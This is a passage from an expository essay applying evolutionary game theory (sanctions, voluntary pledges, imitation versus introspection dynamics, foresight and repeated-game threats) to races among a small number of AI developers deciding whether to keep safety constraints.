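The boundaries show which policy has better odds, but not how much better. When developers can only be compliers or unconstrained, and they rarely explore, they spend the following shares of time unconstrained.

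| Setback risk | Five developers, β = 0.01 | Five developers, β = 0.1 | A hundred developers, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 77% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 89% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 6% | below 0.1% |

A risk of 0.8 lies between the two boundaries, so the model predicts mostly safe development with a hundred developers but mostly unsafe development with five. At β = 0.01, however, the five developers are split fairly evenly between safe and unsafe development at risks of 0.8 and 0.9, so the shift in the boundary makes little difference.

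Chance also changes the result for the cycle with compliers. At a risk of 0.6 and β = 0.01, with a sanction that stops both parties, five developers are enforcers 36 percent of the time, compliers 22 percent and unconstrained 43 percent. Under the same sanction, a hundred developers are unconstrained 99 percent of the time. The group of five can recover from being unconstrained because a lone enforcer takes over in 18 percent of attempts. At β = 0.1 that success rate falls to 3 percent, and the five developers are unconstrained 81 percent of the time.

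### Pledges that only bind those who make them

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) looks for sanctions that would work in the dilemma zone without suppressing useful risk-taking. In its model, the two developers can agree before each race to be safe. Only a developer that breaks such an agreement can be punished, so one that never agreed can take risks freely.

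The model has five policies. Enforcers pledge, keep the pledge and punish a partner that breaks it. Some compliers pledge and keep their word but don't punish, while others are safe without pledging. Some unconstrained developers pledge falsely, and others openly refuse to pledge. A developer that is willing to pledge also races unsafely if its partner refuses.

In simulations with a hundred developers at β = 1, open refusers prevailed at low risk, enforcers at intermediate risk, and compliers without pledges at high risk. These outcomes nearly match those that are best for developers as a group. When sanctions were less efficient, some false pledgers survived. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the sanctions, which suggests that who punishes matters less than punishing only broken promises.

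The finite-population condition shows that this arrangement depends little on the number of developers. When an enforcer meets an open refuser, both race unsafely and earn the same. If pledging costs nothing, these equal payoffs cancel, and enforcers are risk-dominant over refusers whenever p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, for any N above 2. The boundary is the same as for a sanction that stops both parties, but here a lone enforcer earns as much as the refusers around it instead of less, and it earns more than they do as soon as a second enforcer appears. At a risk of 0.6, a lone enforcer takes over an industry of five with probability 0.22 at β = 0.01 and 0.35 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.18 and 0.03 under unconditional punishment.

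Most of this advantage comes from the enforcer's willingness to race unsafely against anyone who won't pledge. To do this, a company would have to drop its safety constraints against one rival while keeping them against another, which is hard with a single flagship model.

### When everyone competes at once

The same difficulty affects every result based on pairs. Frontier developers release their systems into a market where they all compete, rather than racing each rival separately, and if there is a decisive prize, only the leader or leaders get it.

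Han and colleagues do have a version with more than two racers, in which groups of N are drawn from a population of 100. The lower boundary remains 1 − 1/s. The upper one becomes

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s),

where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For groups of five and s = 1.5 this is 0.94, so the compliance zone nearly disappears. A single unconstrained developer is enough to take the prize from all the compliers in its group, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

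These groups of five are still drawn from a much larger population, so a complier can do well in an all-safe group while unconstrained developers do badly in other groups, and others can then copy the complier. If the five developers are the whole industry, there are no other groups. As long as one of the five is unconstrained, the compliers get none of the prize, so they do worse than unconstrained developers in every mixed state. They earn the reward for safety only when all five are safe, and then there is no unconstrained developer to compare them with. Extending the derivation to this case shows that when the prize is large, imitation never favours unconditional safety at any risk below 100%.

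The effects of sanctions also change. Suppose that one enforcer can stop all its unconstrained rivals by giving up its own progress. Nobody then wins while both policies are present, so unconstrained developers earn 0 and enforcers earn −c, whatever the risk. At β = 0.01, this is almost the same as neutral drift, and a lone enforcer takes over with probability 0.196. At β = 1, the probability is 0.012, the same as for a lone complier in the enforcement example, because both earn exactly 1 less than their rivals at every step.

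| Who races whom (s = 1.5, large prize) | Safety favoured without sanctions | Safety favoured if sanctions stop both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from a large population | above 0.78 | above 0.33 |
| Pairs from an industry of five | above 0.85 | above 0.33 |
| Groups of five from a large population | above 0.94 | above 0.33 |
| All five in one race | never | never, but nearly neutral at low β |

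The finding that inefficient sanctions work if they are strong enough therefore depends on the races being separate. In a single race, an enforcer must keep some of its own speed. If it stops its rivals and still finishes, it wins the prize and leads at every stage, however low the risk. Efficiency then matters more than strength, as in ordinary punishment games, and over-regulation is again possible. Han and colleagues expect a many-player version of their pledge model to give the same qualitative results. That is plausible for groups drawn from a large population, but not for a group that is the entire industry.

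Real competition lies in between. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, point out that some companies compete in many markets and others in only a few. They placed the race on networks of 100 to about 1,000 developers, where each competes only with its neighbours. On regular lattices, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the outcome hardly changed. On scale-free networks, where a few developers have very many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour fell in almost all conditions. In an industry of five, the number of connections can't vary nearly as much. The industry could still consist of partly separate markets, and the results for pairs would then apply to ordinary sales. But the dilemma zone exists because of the final prize, and if that prize is a single lead over everyone else, the single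 race describes the competition better.

Recent studies have begun to vary the number of racers, though not within this model of punishment. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the race in groups of three to five and found no steady change in unsafe play as groups grew. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compared an evolutionary model with human choices. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that choose their speed strategically instead of copying one another. In its calibrated cases, total risk rises with the number of laboratories.

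Most models that include regulators or the media add further populations. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models users who can rely on media reports about which developers are safe. Careless developers can then lose customers without any rival giving up some of its own payoff to sanction them, which removes second-order free-riding among developers. The problem moves to users, who must pay for reliable reporting. Safety collapses if the reports are too inaccurate or too expensive. The paper derives its main results from replicator equations and checks them with simulations of finite populations.

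*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) also lets regulators change their behaviour. It models developers, users, commentators and regulators as separate finite populations, and each player imitates others in its own population. One could set the number of developers in such a model to five, but the number of regulators would have to shrink too, and a lone regulator would have nobody to imitate.

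## Copying a rival or reckoning one's own payoff

In every calculation so far, developers changed policy by copying one another (premise 3) or, occasionally, by trying something at random. A company can also estimate what it would earn under a different policy. Among five developers, comparing its payoff with a rival's and making this estimate sometimes lead a company to opposite conclusions about the same policy.

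### Three ways to revise a policy

An imitator compares its payoff with a rival's. Under introspection dynamics, a player compares its payoff with what it would have earned by acting differently. Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe (2022), in *Introspection dynamics*, define the rule for two players. At each step, one player, picked at random, draws an alternative from its own set of strategies. It works out what the alternative would have earned if the other player had acted as before, and switches with probability

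p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))),

where π is the payoff it received and π′ the hypothetical one. This is the formula for pairwise comparison, with the player's own hypothetical payoff in place of the rival's actual one. It works equally well for five players.

Under a third rule, best reply with occasional errors, the player adopts whichever strategy would earn it the most given what the others are doing, except for rare mistakes. As Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe note, the player must know the whole payoff table to do this, whereas introspection compares only two strategies at a time. With two policies and a large β, best reply and introspection are practically the same.

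Introspection and best reply both let a developer adopt a policy that no rival uses, which an imitator can do only by exploring. Under introspection with any finite β, developers who all use the same policy will therefore eventually diverge, even without exploration. This means fixation probabilities don't apply, but we can still calculate the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run.

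### The five developers again

Take the original two policies, enforcing and being unconstrained, and suppose that j of a developer's N − 1 rivals enforce. Its gain from enforcing rather than being unconstrained is

G(j) = σj/(N − 1) − τ − κ(N − 1 − j)/(N − 1).

The table shows the two comparisons at the usual values (τ = 1, κ = 0.5, σ = 4 and five developers). Its last column is for a benefit g, explained below.

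| Developers already enforcing | Enforcer's lead over an unconstrained rival | Newcomer's gain from joining | Newcomer's gain if g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −1.5 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2.375 |
| 4 | 2.875 | 3 | 3.5 |

An unconstrained developer makes much the same decision whether it copies a rival or calculates its own payoff. It is unlikely to join a lone enforcer and likely to join two. The two rules differ on whether existing enforcers should continue. When two developers enforce, each earns −1.375 while its unconstrained rivals earn −2, so an enforcer that imitates has no reason to change. But if one of the two quit, only one enforcer would be left to sanction it, and it would earn −1. An enforcer that calculates its own payoff therefore has reason to quit, and at β = 1 it does so 59 percent of the time when it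 reconsiders.

The unconstrained rivals earn −2 rather than −1 because the enforcer sanctions them too, lowering each rival's payoff by σ/(N − 1) = 1. An imitator counts that damage in its own favour, which is the spite effect, but a developer that looks only at its own payoff does not. The damage therefore accounts for the whole difference between leading by 0.625 and losing 0.375 by staying.

Without that effect, the threshold is the same as in the replicator equation. G(j) is zero when a third of a developer's rivals enforce, however many developers there are. With four rivals, a third is 1.33, so a developer gains by joining only if at least two of them enforce.

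When developers imitated one another and anyone could sanction anyone, the most common policy was to drop all safety constraints and attack everybody. Leaving out the spite effect also removes the incentive for these attacks, because a developer that considers only its own payoff spends κ on an attack and gains nothing unless it wins some of its victims' business.

### How much chance can do

In the long run, the share of time with k enforcers is proportional to

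(N choose k) × exp(β × [G(0) + … + G(k − 1)]),

where the first factor is the number of ways to pick k developers out of N. For five developers at β = 1, all five enforce 71 percent of the time and none do 2 percent of the time. On average 90 percent of developers are enforcers. Imitation gave 99 percent for the same two policies when exploration was rare, so the rule makes only a modest difference here.

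For a hundred developers, it matters enormously whether they copy rivals or weigh their own payoffs. Under imitation, a lone enforcer had about three chances in a trillion of spreading enforcement through the industry. Under introspection at β = 1, a developer in an unconstrained industry chooses enforcement with probability 0.18 each time it considers the option, even if nobody else enforces. Once 18 percent enforce, the probability rises to about 0.33, and once a third do, it reaches one half. The industry drifts across the threshold and settles at around 94 percent enforcers. Imitators can't do this because they need an example to copy, and a lone enforcer among a hundred is a poor example.

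The large industry loses this advantage when developers respond more precisely to payoffs. At β = 5, a developer in an unconstrained industry chooses enforcement about once in every 1,800 times it considers its options. Among five developers, roughly a quarter of these attempts spread to all five, so the industry leaves the unconstrained state after about 7,000 such considerations on average. An industry of a hundred developers would practically never leave it. Having few developers therefore matters under introspection too, but only if developers seldom choose an option that looks worse for them.

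### Counting the errors

A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it doesn't vanish as the probability of an error goes to zero. To find such states, one counts how many errors it takes to leave each candidate. The state that takes more errors to leave is stochastically stable, because each additional error makes leaving far less likely.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which strategies that are currently more successful spread, while mutations keep occurring. In symmetric games with two players, two strategies and two strict equilibria, this process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe find the same for introspection in a stag hunt when selection is strong. In the enforcement example, enforcing is risk-dominant because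 x* is below one half.

Under best reply, two developers must take up enforcement by mistake before a third gains by joining them. Once all five enforce, three must drop their constraints by mistake before a remaining enforcer gains by quitting. Enforcement is therefore stochastically stable, since it takes fewer mistakes to reach than to leave. When developers copy the highest earner instead, reaching enforcement still takes two mistakes, but leaving it takes four. The difference is due to the spite effect, which lets two remaining enforcers earn more than their rivals.

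A margin of one error is fragile. If adopting safety constraints and starting to sanction rivals each take a separate mistake, two new enforcers require four errors, and the unconstrained industry becomes the stable one. The size of the industry also determines whether the long-run outcome would arrive within anyone's lifetime. With a hundred developers, establishing enforcement takes 33 errors and undoing it takes 66, which still favours enforcement, but 33 overlapping errors are so improbable that the industry would stay wherever it began.

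### Compliers under introspection

Compliers change this result. A complier never earns less than an enforcer facing the same rivals, so a developer that compares all its options by its own payoff never has a reason to prefer enforcing. It is at best indifferent, when all its rivals are safe.

An imitator can't copy compliance until somebody tries it, so enforcement can spread in the meantime. An introspective developer considers complying from the start.

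Solving for all 21 possible states of five developers and three policies gives these averages at β = 1.

| Rule | Enforcers | Compliers | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, very rare exploration | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| Imitation, 10% exploration | 44% | 26% | 29% |
| Introspection | 32% | 35% | 33% |

Under introspection the policies are almost equally common, as they would be if developers ignored payoffs and chose at random. Payoffs still matter, but they favor dropping constraints when none of a developer's rivals is an enforcer and complying when more than one is. The industry averages 1.6 enforcers, so developers are often near the point where the two choices have equal payoffs.

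The outcome is worse when developers calculate their own payoffs more carefully. Suppose that they never choose an inferior option and decide ties by chance. In a safe industry, enforcers and compliers earn the same, so the number of enforcers drifts until some developer has none among its rivals. That developer drops its constraints, the remaining enforcers would earn more by complying than by imposing sanctions, and eventually all five developers are unconstrained. They stay that way because no single developer gains by changing. Since the industry reaches this state without any errors, it is the only stochastically stable one.

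### A benefit that the developer shares

Suppose each constrained developer gives every developer, including itself, a benefit g, for instance by making a shared disaster less likely. If three of five developers are constrained, all five receive 3g. Under imitation, a developer compares its payoff with a rival's, and the benefit cancels because both payoffs include it, as it did in the replicator equation.

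A developer considering its own change of policy compares different totals, 3g if it stays unconstrained and 4g if it joins, so its gain from enforcing is now G(j) + g. With g = 0.5, following a lone enforcer brings a gain of 0.125 instead of a loss of 0.375, so one enforcer is enough to make enforcing worthwhile for a second developer. It now takes one error to shift an unconstrained industry to enforcement and four to shift an industry of enforcers away from it. At β = 1, the average share of enforcers rises from 90 to 96 percent when only these two policies are available.

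Having few developers also helps because each one bears a noticeable share of the harm it causes. This differs from the spite effect, which came from inflicting noticeable harm on others. Suppose careless development exposes each developer to an expected loss of 2.5, and all developers contribute equally to the risk. If one of five developers adopts safety constraints, it removes a fifth of the risk, so g = 0.5. If one of a hundred does, it removes a hundredth, and g is only 0.025. With two developers, g is 1.25, which is more than the alignment tax, so each gains by complying even without sanctions.

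The calculation assumes that risk falls by the same amount with each developer that becomes safe. That may be wrong for AI, where a single careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose that each careless developer independently causes a disaster with probability one half, and that a disaster reduces every developer's payoff by 2.5. The first of five developers to become safe lowers the probability of disaster only from 97 to 94 percent and gains 0.08 from doing so. The second gains 0.16, which is too little to make following a lone enforcer worthwhile. Only the last gains as much as 1.25, so the benefit is smallest when few developers are safe and enforcement most needs help.

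A shared benefit doesn't solve the problem of compliers either, because they receive as much of it as enforcers do. If g is below τ, developers in an industry of compliers still become careless because nobody sanctions them for it. If g is above τ, every developer gains by being safe and sanctions are unnecessary. The benefit also covers only the developers' own losses, so they have no reason to count harm to the public unless somebody makes them liable for it.

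### The cooperation ceiling

In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove a general result about this difference between the rules. They call a rule purely extrinsic if strategy changes depend only on payoffs in the current state, higher earnings make a strategy more likely to be copied, and the rule has no built-in preference for one strategy. The Moran process and pairwise comparison both qualify. A rule is purely intrinsic if a player's decision depends only on its own payoffs, as in introspection dynamics.

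Their main theorem concerns games in which players either cooperate or defect. It assumes that in every state, each defector earns more than each cooperator, and that random changes are equally likely in either direction. Under the extrinsic rules they study, cooperators then make up at most half of the population on average.

The proof compares the real process with one in which everybody earns the same. In any mixed state, it raises the cooperators' payoffs to that of the lowest-earning defector and lowers the other defectors' payoffs to the same level. This makes copying cooperation more likely and copying defection less likely, so the equal-payoff process has at least as many cooperators in the long run. In that process the two strategies differ only in name, so each averages half the population. The proof also requires that, when payoffs are equal, starting with more cooperators never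 leads to fewer at the next step. This holds for both the Moran process and pairwise comparison.

The ceiling applies even when cooperating benefits the cooperator. In a public goods game with N players and a multiplier of r, a contributor gets back r/N of its own contribution. If r exceeds N, each player gains by contributing, whatever the others do. But defectors still earn more than contributors in the same group, because they receive an equal share without contributing, so imitators copy the defectors.

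Foster and colleagues calculated the long-run level of cooperation for groups of two to eight with unequal contributions. Under pairwise comparison, cooperation did not exceed one half in any of the 28,000 parameter combinations. Under introspection, it never exceeded one half when r was below N, but did in 90 percent of combinations when r was above N. One of the ten β values they used was zero, where payoffs have no influence, which probably accounts for the remaining 10 percent. Simulations with up to a hundred players gave the same pattern.

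For AI developers, the theorem covers an industry without sanctions that contains only compliers and unconstrained developers, where compliers always earn τ less. If g is 1.5, every developer would still gain 0.5 by complying. At β = 1 and with rare exploration, five imitators all comply only 2 percent of the time, while an introspective developer complies 62 percent of the time. The theorem doesn't cover the enforcement example, because two or more enforcers outearn unconstrained developers. Sanctions, unlike a shared benefit, can therefore lift imitators above the ceiling.

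An industry might also contain both kinds of developer. Foster and colleagues studied a group of eight that mixed Moran players with introspective ones. They found that cooperation could exceed one half if r was above N and enough players were introspective. More introspective players were needed when selection among the Moran players was stronger. When r was below N, introspective players reduced cooperation.

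### When it matters who enforces

So far the five developers have been identical, so the number of enforcers was enough to describe the whole industry. Real developers differ in what safety costs them, how much a disaster would hurt them and how badly they can hurt a rival. These differences make imitation a poor guide, since a policy that suits one developer may not suit another that copies it. Introspection avoids this problem because each developer compares its own payoffs under the two policies.

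When developers are unequal, the model must track what each one does, so five developers choosing between two policies have 32 possible states instead of six. The analysis is simpler for additive games, where a player's gain from switching doesn't depend on what the others do. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, prove that in the long run players in these games behave independently, even if they differ in β and sometimes act at random. In a public goods game with N players, player i contributes more than half the time when its multiplier rᵢ exceeds N, provided that random changes are equally likely in both directions. In one example, three players with multipliers of 1, 3 and 9 contribute 27, 50 and 90 percent of the time.

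Without sanctions, the compliance game is additive if the benefit g doesn't depend on what other developers do. Each developer then compares only its own τ with its own g. Sanctions make the game non-additive because being unconstrained gets worse as more rivals enforce, and it can also matter which rivals do.

Suppose one developer supplies computing power to the others and can therefore impose a loss of 2 on each unconstrained rival, while each of the other four can impose only two thirds. A smaller developer facing four enforcers still loses 4 by being unconstrained, as before. If the supplier alone enforces, each smaller developer gains 0.625 by joining. If a smaller developer alone enforces, the other three smaller developers would each lose 0.71 by joining, so a lone enforcer can get enforcement started only if it is the supplier. The supplier would have to keep enforcing until two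 others had joined, even though quitting before then would raise its own payoff.

Sometimes one enforcer is enough. Reporting an unsafe rival to a regulator may be an example, since a second report adds little. This is a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one player acts, but each would prefer that someone else do it. Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe show that under strong selection, the player with the lower cost volunteers with certainty. They also study a version in which the benefit shrinks while the players wait for each other. The low-cost player then usually acts at once, and a larger difference in costs shortens the delay. Unequal costs can therefore determine which developer enforces, while identical developers could take a long time to settle this.

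Developers may also differ in how closely they follow payoffs. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let two introspective players have different values of β. In a prisoner's dilemma, the player with the higher β defects more often and earns more. In one of their snowdrift games, where each player prefers to cooperate only if the other doesn't, the player with the lower β earns more. When the lower-β player is the only one cooperating, it has little to lose by stopping and often stops by chance. The other player then responds by cooperating. Similarly, a developer that follows payoffs loosely could leave enforcement to one that follows them more closely.

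Relative success may matter even if no developer ever copies a rival, because investors and customers decide which companies survive. *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two processes. Each player has a set of available strategies and chooses among them by introspection, while the sets themselves spread more slowly according to relative success. Some players can cooperate or opt out, for example, while others can cooperate or defect. When introspection is weak, players who can defect do better than those who can only cooperate or opt out. When introspection is strong and the benefits of cooperation are high, players who can cooperate or opt out do best overall, because they stop cooperating with defectors but continue cooperating with one another. An industry might work similarly, with boards reckoning their own payoffs from year to year and investors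 moving capital towards the companies that are ahead.

However, Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe call the introspective player myopic, because it assumes that the other player will keep acting as before. A developer considering whether to become the first enforcer therefore expects to lose 1.5, even if its sanctions would lead the other four to adopt safety constraints within the year.

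## Foresight: punishing to change what rivals do next

The models so far assume that no developer anticipates how others will respond (premise 4), so none becomes an enforcer in order to change its rivals' behaviour. A developer with foresight may accept a loss now if it expects its sanctions to lead rivals to adopt safety constraints. This is deterrence, the reason most people would give for punishing anyone.

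### Punishment that works without a plan

Deterrence needs a target that responds to punishment, but the punisher need not foresee the response. In Roberts' model, defectors start cooperating once punishment has taken more from them than cooperating would. Suppose that punishing costs p and takes q from the target, that cooperating has a net cost of c, and that each cooperative act gives every other member of the group b. A loss of q then induces q/c additional acts of cooperation, so punishing pays for the punisher when

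p < qb/c.

With values typical of laboratory experiments, each unit spent on punishment returns six. In simulations with groups of three, cooperation reached 94 percent and about half of the players were punishers. When defectors didn't respond to punishment, cooperation stayed near 1 percent and punishment almost vanished. Repeated meetings also mattered, with cooperation at 12 percent when players met once and above 90 percent when they met four times.

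The condition is harder to meet in larger groups because the punisher gets a smaller share of what the reformed defector contributes. If punishment lowers the target's payoff by three times as much as the punisher's, contributions must be multiplied by more than a quarter of the group size, which is 1.25 in a group of five and 5 in a group of twenty.

In the model in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, punishers cannot gain by getting ahead of their targets, because the punisher loses 1 and the target loses only 0.9. Free-riders remember who has punished them and cooperate whenever that player is present. In one typical run with groups of five, players came to punish a free-rider about 20 percent of the time, which gives a 59 percent chance that at least one of the other four does so. This was enough for players to cooperate about 90 percent of the time even when no one present had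 punished them. When the simulation erased players' memories, punishment fell to almost zero.

No player in either model looks ahead. Players with a tendency to punish leave more descendants, and the tendency spreads over hundreds or thousands of generations. Five companies don't have that long, so they would have to work out the benefit of punishing in advance. A company that can do that can also tell when punishing is pointless. Unlike an evolved punisher, it won't spend resources punishing a rival that is about to leave the industry.

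### A leader and a subordinate

*Foresight in a Game of Leadership* (Perry and Gavrilets, 2020) compares foresight with other ways of making decisions in a two-player game. A subordinate can give up c to produce a good worth b, and a leader receives a share θ of the good. The leader can give up h to inspect. If it finds that the subordinate has produced nothing, it gives up a further k to impose a punishment of d.

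Suppose b = 3, c = 2 and d = 1, the two split the good equally (θ = 0.5), and h = k = 0.5. The payoffs are then as follows, with the subordinate's first.

| | Leader inspects | Leader doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate produces | −0.5, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Subordinate shirks | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The subordinate produces only if it expects an inspection. But the leader earns more by not inspecting, whatever the subordinate does, so in the only Nash equilibrium the leader doesn't inspect and the subordinate doesn't produce.

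More sophisticated reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In level-k reasoning, a level-1 player assumes that the other player acts at random, a level-2 player assumes that the other is at level 1, and so on. In fictitious play, each player estimates from past rounds how often the other takes each action and responds accordingly. Perry and Gavrilets show that neither method leads the leader to inspect. Errors don't change this unless they are very frequent, and reinforcement learning, where players repeat what has worked, doesn't lead to inspection either. A leader using any of these methods may predict the subordinate's next action quite accurately, but it never considers that an inspection could change that action.

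Perry and Gavrilets then give the leader a forecast. It expects the subordinate to produce in the next round if, and only if, it inspects in this one. It gives a weight of ω to the next round and 1 − ω to the present one. If the subordinate is already producing, inspecting is worthwhile when ωθb > (1 − ω)h, that is, when

ω > h/(θb + h).

If the subordinate is shirking, punishing also reduces the leader's payoff, so the threshold rises to (h + k)/(θb + h + k). In the numerical example, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.4. Below 0.25, the only equilibrium is still the one in which nothing gets done. Between 0.25 and 0.4, a second equilibrium with inspection and production also exists, so the outcome depends on where the players start. Above 0.4, only the equilibrium with inspection and production remains.

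A weight of 0.4 means that the next round counts two thirds as much as the present one. The model's leader looks only one round ahead. If it considered all later rounds, it would start inspecting a shirking subordinate when each round counted more than half as much as the one before, because punishment lowers its payoff in only one round, while production raises it in every round after that.

Enforcement can also arise in this game without foresight. Perry and Gavrilets simulated many pairs of leaders and subordinates. When leaders copied more successful leaders and subordinates copied more successful subordinates, nobody made any effort. When subordinates instead gave the best response to their leader's last action, leaders who inspected earned more, and other leaders copied them. Deterrence needs a target who responds to the leader's actions, while foresight lets the first leader inspect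 before there is any success to copy.

The leader also has advantages that an AI developer lacks: it has one subordinate, knows how that subordinate will respond, and cannot be punished. In *Collective Action Problem in Heterogeneous Groups with Punishment and Foresight*, Perry, Shrestha and colleagues (2018) simulated larger groups in which anyone could punish free-riders. With limited foresight, the groups overcame first-order and second-order free-riding. In unequal groups, powerful members specialised in punishing while weaker ones mostly contributed. Foresight increased cooperation but did not always increase payoffs.

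This division of labour would suit an industry in which one developer supplies computing power to the rest. But inequality can also undermine enforcement. The Nottingham School of Economics describes an experiment by Felix Kölle in which groups whose members valued a public good unequally were worse at cooperating, and at enforcing cooperation, than groups whose members valued it equally.

### Leading an industry of five

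In the enforcement example, suppose again that each safe developer gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of g = 0.5. All five are unconstrained and earn 0. One of them considers becoming an enforcer and expects its rivals to respond to its policy one period later.

| | First period | Each later period |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leads | 0 | 0 |
| The leader | −1 | 1.5 |
| Each of its rivals | −0.5 | 1.5 |

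At first, the leader loses 1 to the alignment tax and 0.5 to sanctioning, and gains 0.5 from its own safety. Each rival loses 1 to the sanctions. A rival that becomes safe loses 1 to the tax instead, but also gains 0.5 from its own contribution to safety, so all four have reason to change. Once all five are safe, each loses 1 to the tax and gains 2.5.

Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff a period from now. Leading is worthwhile when −1 + 1.5δ/(1 − δ) is positive, which means δ > 0.4. An introspective developer in the same position would consider only the loss of 1.

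The condition is easy to meet if a period lasts a year, since a company that discounts the future by 10 percent a year has a δ of about 0.9. At that value, a leader that gives up after one period without followers needs only a 7.4 percent chance that all four follow to justify the attempt. If it waits for a rival to lead next period, it gains 1 now but is 2 worse off next period, so it does better by leading at once whenever δ exceeds 0.5.

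Second-order free-riding does less damage here than in the earlier models. The four rivals would rather be compliers than enforcers, but the leader loses nothing by enforcing, since it has nobody left to sanction and receives 1.5 per period either way. It also doesn't drift into merely complying, as the last enforcer could under imitation or introspection, because it expects the compliers to drop their constraints if it stops enforcing. Nobody would sanction the leader for dropping its own constraints, but doing so would gain it 0.5 for one period and lose it 1.5 in every later period, which leaves it worse off if δ is above 0.25. However, enforcement then depends on one company, and a merger or a new chief executive there could end it.

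The leader's stake in its rivals' safety matters more than its patience. If g is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the leader loses 1.25 at first and gains only 0.25 in each later period, so punishing is worthwhile only if δ exceeds 0.83. At g = 0.2, the safe industry earns the same as the careless one, so no amount of patience makes punishing worthwhile.

With g = 0, a lone enforcer deters nobody, because its sanction of 1 only equals the tax a rival would take on by complying. Two enforcers together would deter the other three, because each unconstrained developer would then lose 2. But the two enforcers would have no commercial reason to do so, since all five developers would end up earning −1. They would have to care about something outside these payoffs, such as harm to the public.

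Foresight also depends on there being few developers. Suppose again that careless development lowers each developer's payoff by 2.5 in total, so that g = 2.5/N. A single enforcer can then deter all its rivals in an industry of up to seven developers. In an industry of a hundred, 25 would have to start enforcing together before the others had reason to follow, and no developer could expect to bring that about by its own decision. *Diversity and Collective Action*, an early model of agents who consider how their actions will affect what others do, finds that cooperation in very large groups can last a long time and then suddenly break down.

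### Threats in a repeated game

If everyone has foresight, sanctions may not be necessary. Suppose five compliers with g = 0.5 agree that if one of them drops its constraints, the rest will permanently drop theirs. A developer that breaks the agreement earns 2 for one period and 0 from then on, but 1.5 per period if it complies. It is better off complying if δ exceeds 0.25.

This is a simple case of the folk theorem, an influential version of which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986. If a game repeats indefinitely and players are patient enough, an equilibrium can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. With three or more players, the proof also requires that the game allow enough variety in how payoffs are divided. Players punish a deviator for a limited time, and anyone who fails to take part becomes the next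 target, which in principle solves second-order free-riding.

The theorem is much less useful as a prediction, because patience makes safe development possible without making it likely. Five developers who stay unconstrained whatever happens are also in equilibrium when g is below the tax, and so are many groups that alternate between safety and carelessness.

The patience needed often rises with the number of players. The standard case is price competition, in which N firms charge a high price and share the profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period, after which competition reduces everyone's profit to zero. Keeping the price high is worthwhile only if

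δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.99 for a hundred. It rises because each firm's share of the profit shrinks as the number of firms grows, while the profit from cheating stays the same.

Safety agreements don't always follow this pattern. In the agreement among compliers, cheating saves a developer at most the alignment tax, however many rivals it has. With the same total stake of 2.5, the δ needed rises from 0.25 for five developers to 0.33 for ten and 0.39 for a hundred, and never exceeds 0.4. But if cheating wins a market or a lead from all the other developers, the case is closer to price competition, and five developers need a δ of about 0.8.

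Threats also have to be credible. If one of the five compliers cheats, the others are supposed to abandon safety forever, but all five could earn 1.5 again by forgiving the cheat. If they can talk to each other, they will probably forgive, and a developer that foresees this has little reason to fear punishment. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the players would never all gain by calling off its punishments.

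Targeted sanctions fare better. When four enforcers sanction a lone cheat, each loses 0.125 and the cheat loses 4. The enforcers may still be tempted to forgive the cheat and save the 0.125, but much less than when punishing means giving up safety. If together they also gained more than an eighth of what the cheat lost, for example by winning its customers, they would benefit from carrying out the threat and wouldn't want to forgive.

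A reputation for carrying out threats can also make them credible. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) models a large population in which challengers can try to take a resource from its owner, who then either fights or yields. Fighting leaves the owner worse off than yielding, so in a single encounter the threat to fight is not credible. Challengers can give up some of their payoff to learn the owner's reputation. If they learn only what the owner did when last challenged, deterrence often evolves.

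If challengers instead learn how often the owner fights, deterrence breaks down. When the harm from a fight equals the value of the resource, fighting half the time is just enough to deter challengers, so owners settle at that frequency. Because owners then all behave alike, challengers stop making the effort to check reputations. A tough reputation then has no value, so owners start yielding and challengers take everything. Five developers that know one another well are a very different population, but a company that reveals exactly how much enforcement it intends could still undermine deterrence.

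Every kind of threat is weaker when violations can be hidden. With g = 0.5, a developer that drops constraints gains 0.5 after subtracting the safety benefit it loses. Four enforcers deter this if their chance of detecting it is more than one in eight, but a lone leader needs a chance of more than one in two. Late detection also weakens threats. In price competition among five firms, if undercutting stays hidden for four periods, the δ needed to deter it rises from 0.8 to about 0.95, because the undercutting firm keeps the whole profit for longer.

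### When the race has an end

Threats work in repeated games because there is always another round in which to carry them out. A race to a decisive breakthrough may have a last round, and a developer with foresight will take that into account.

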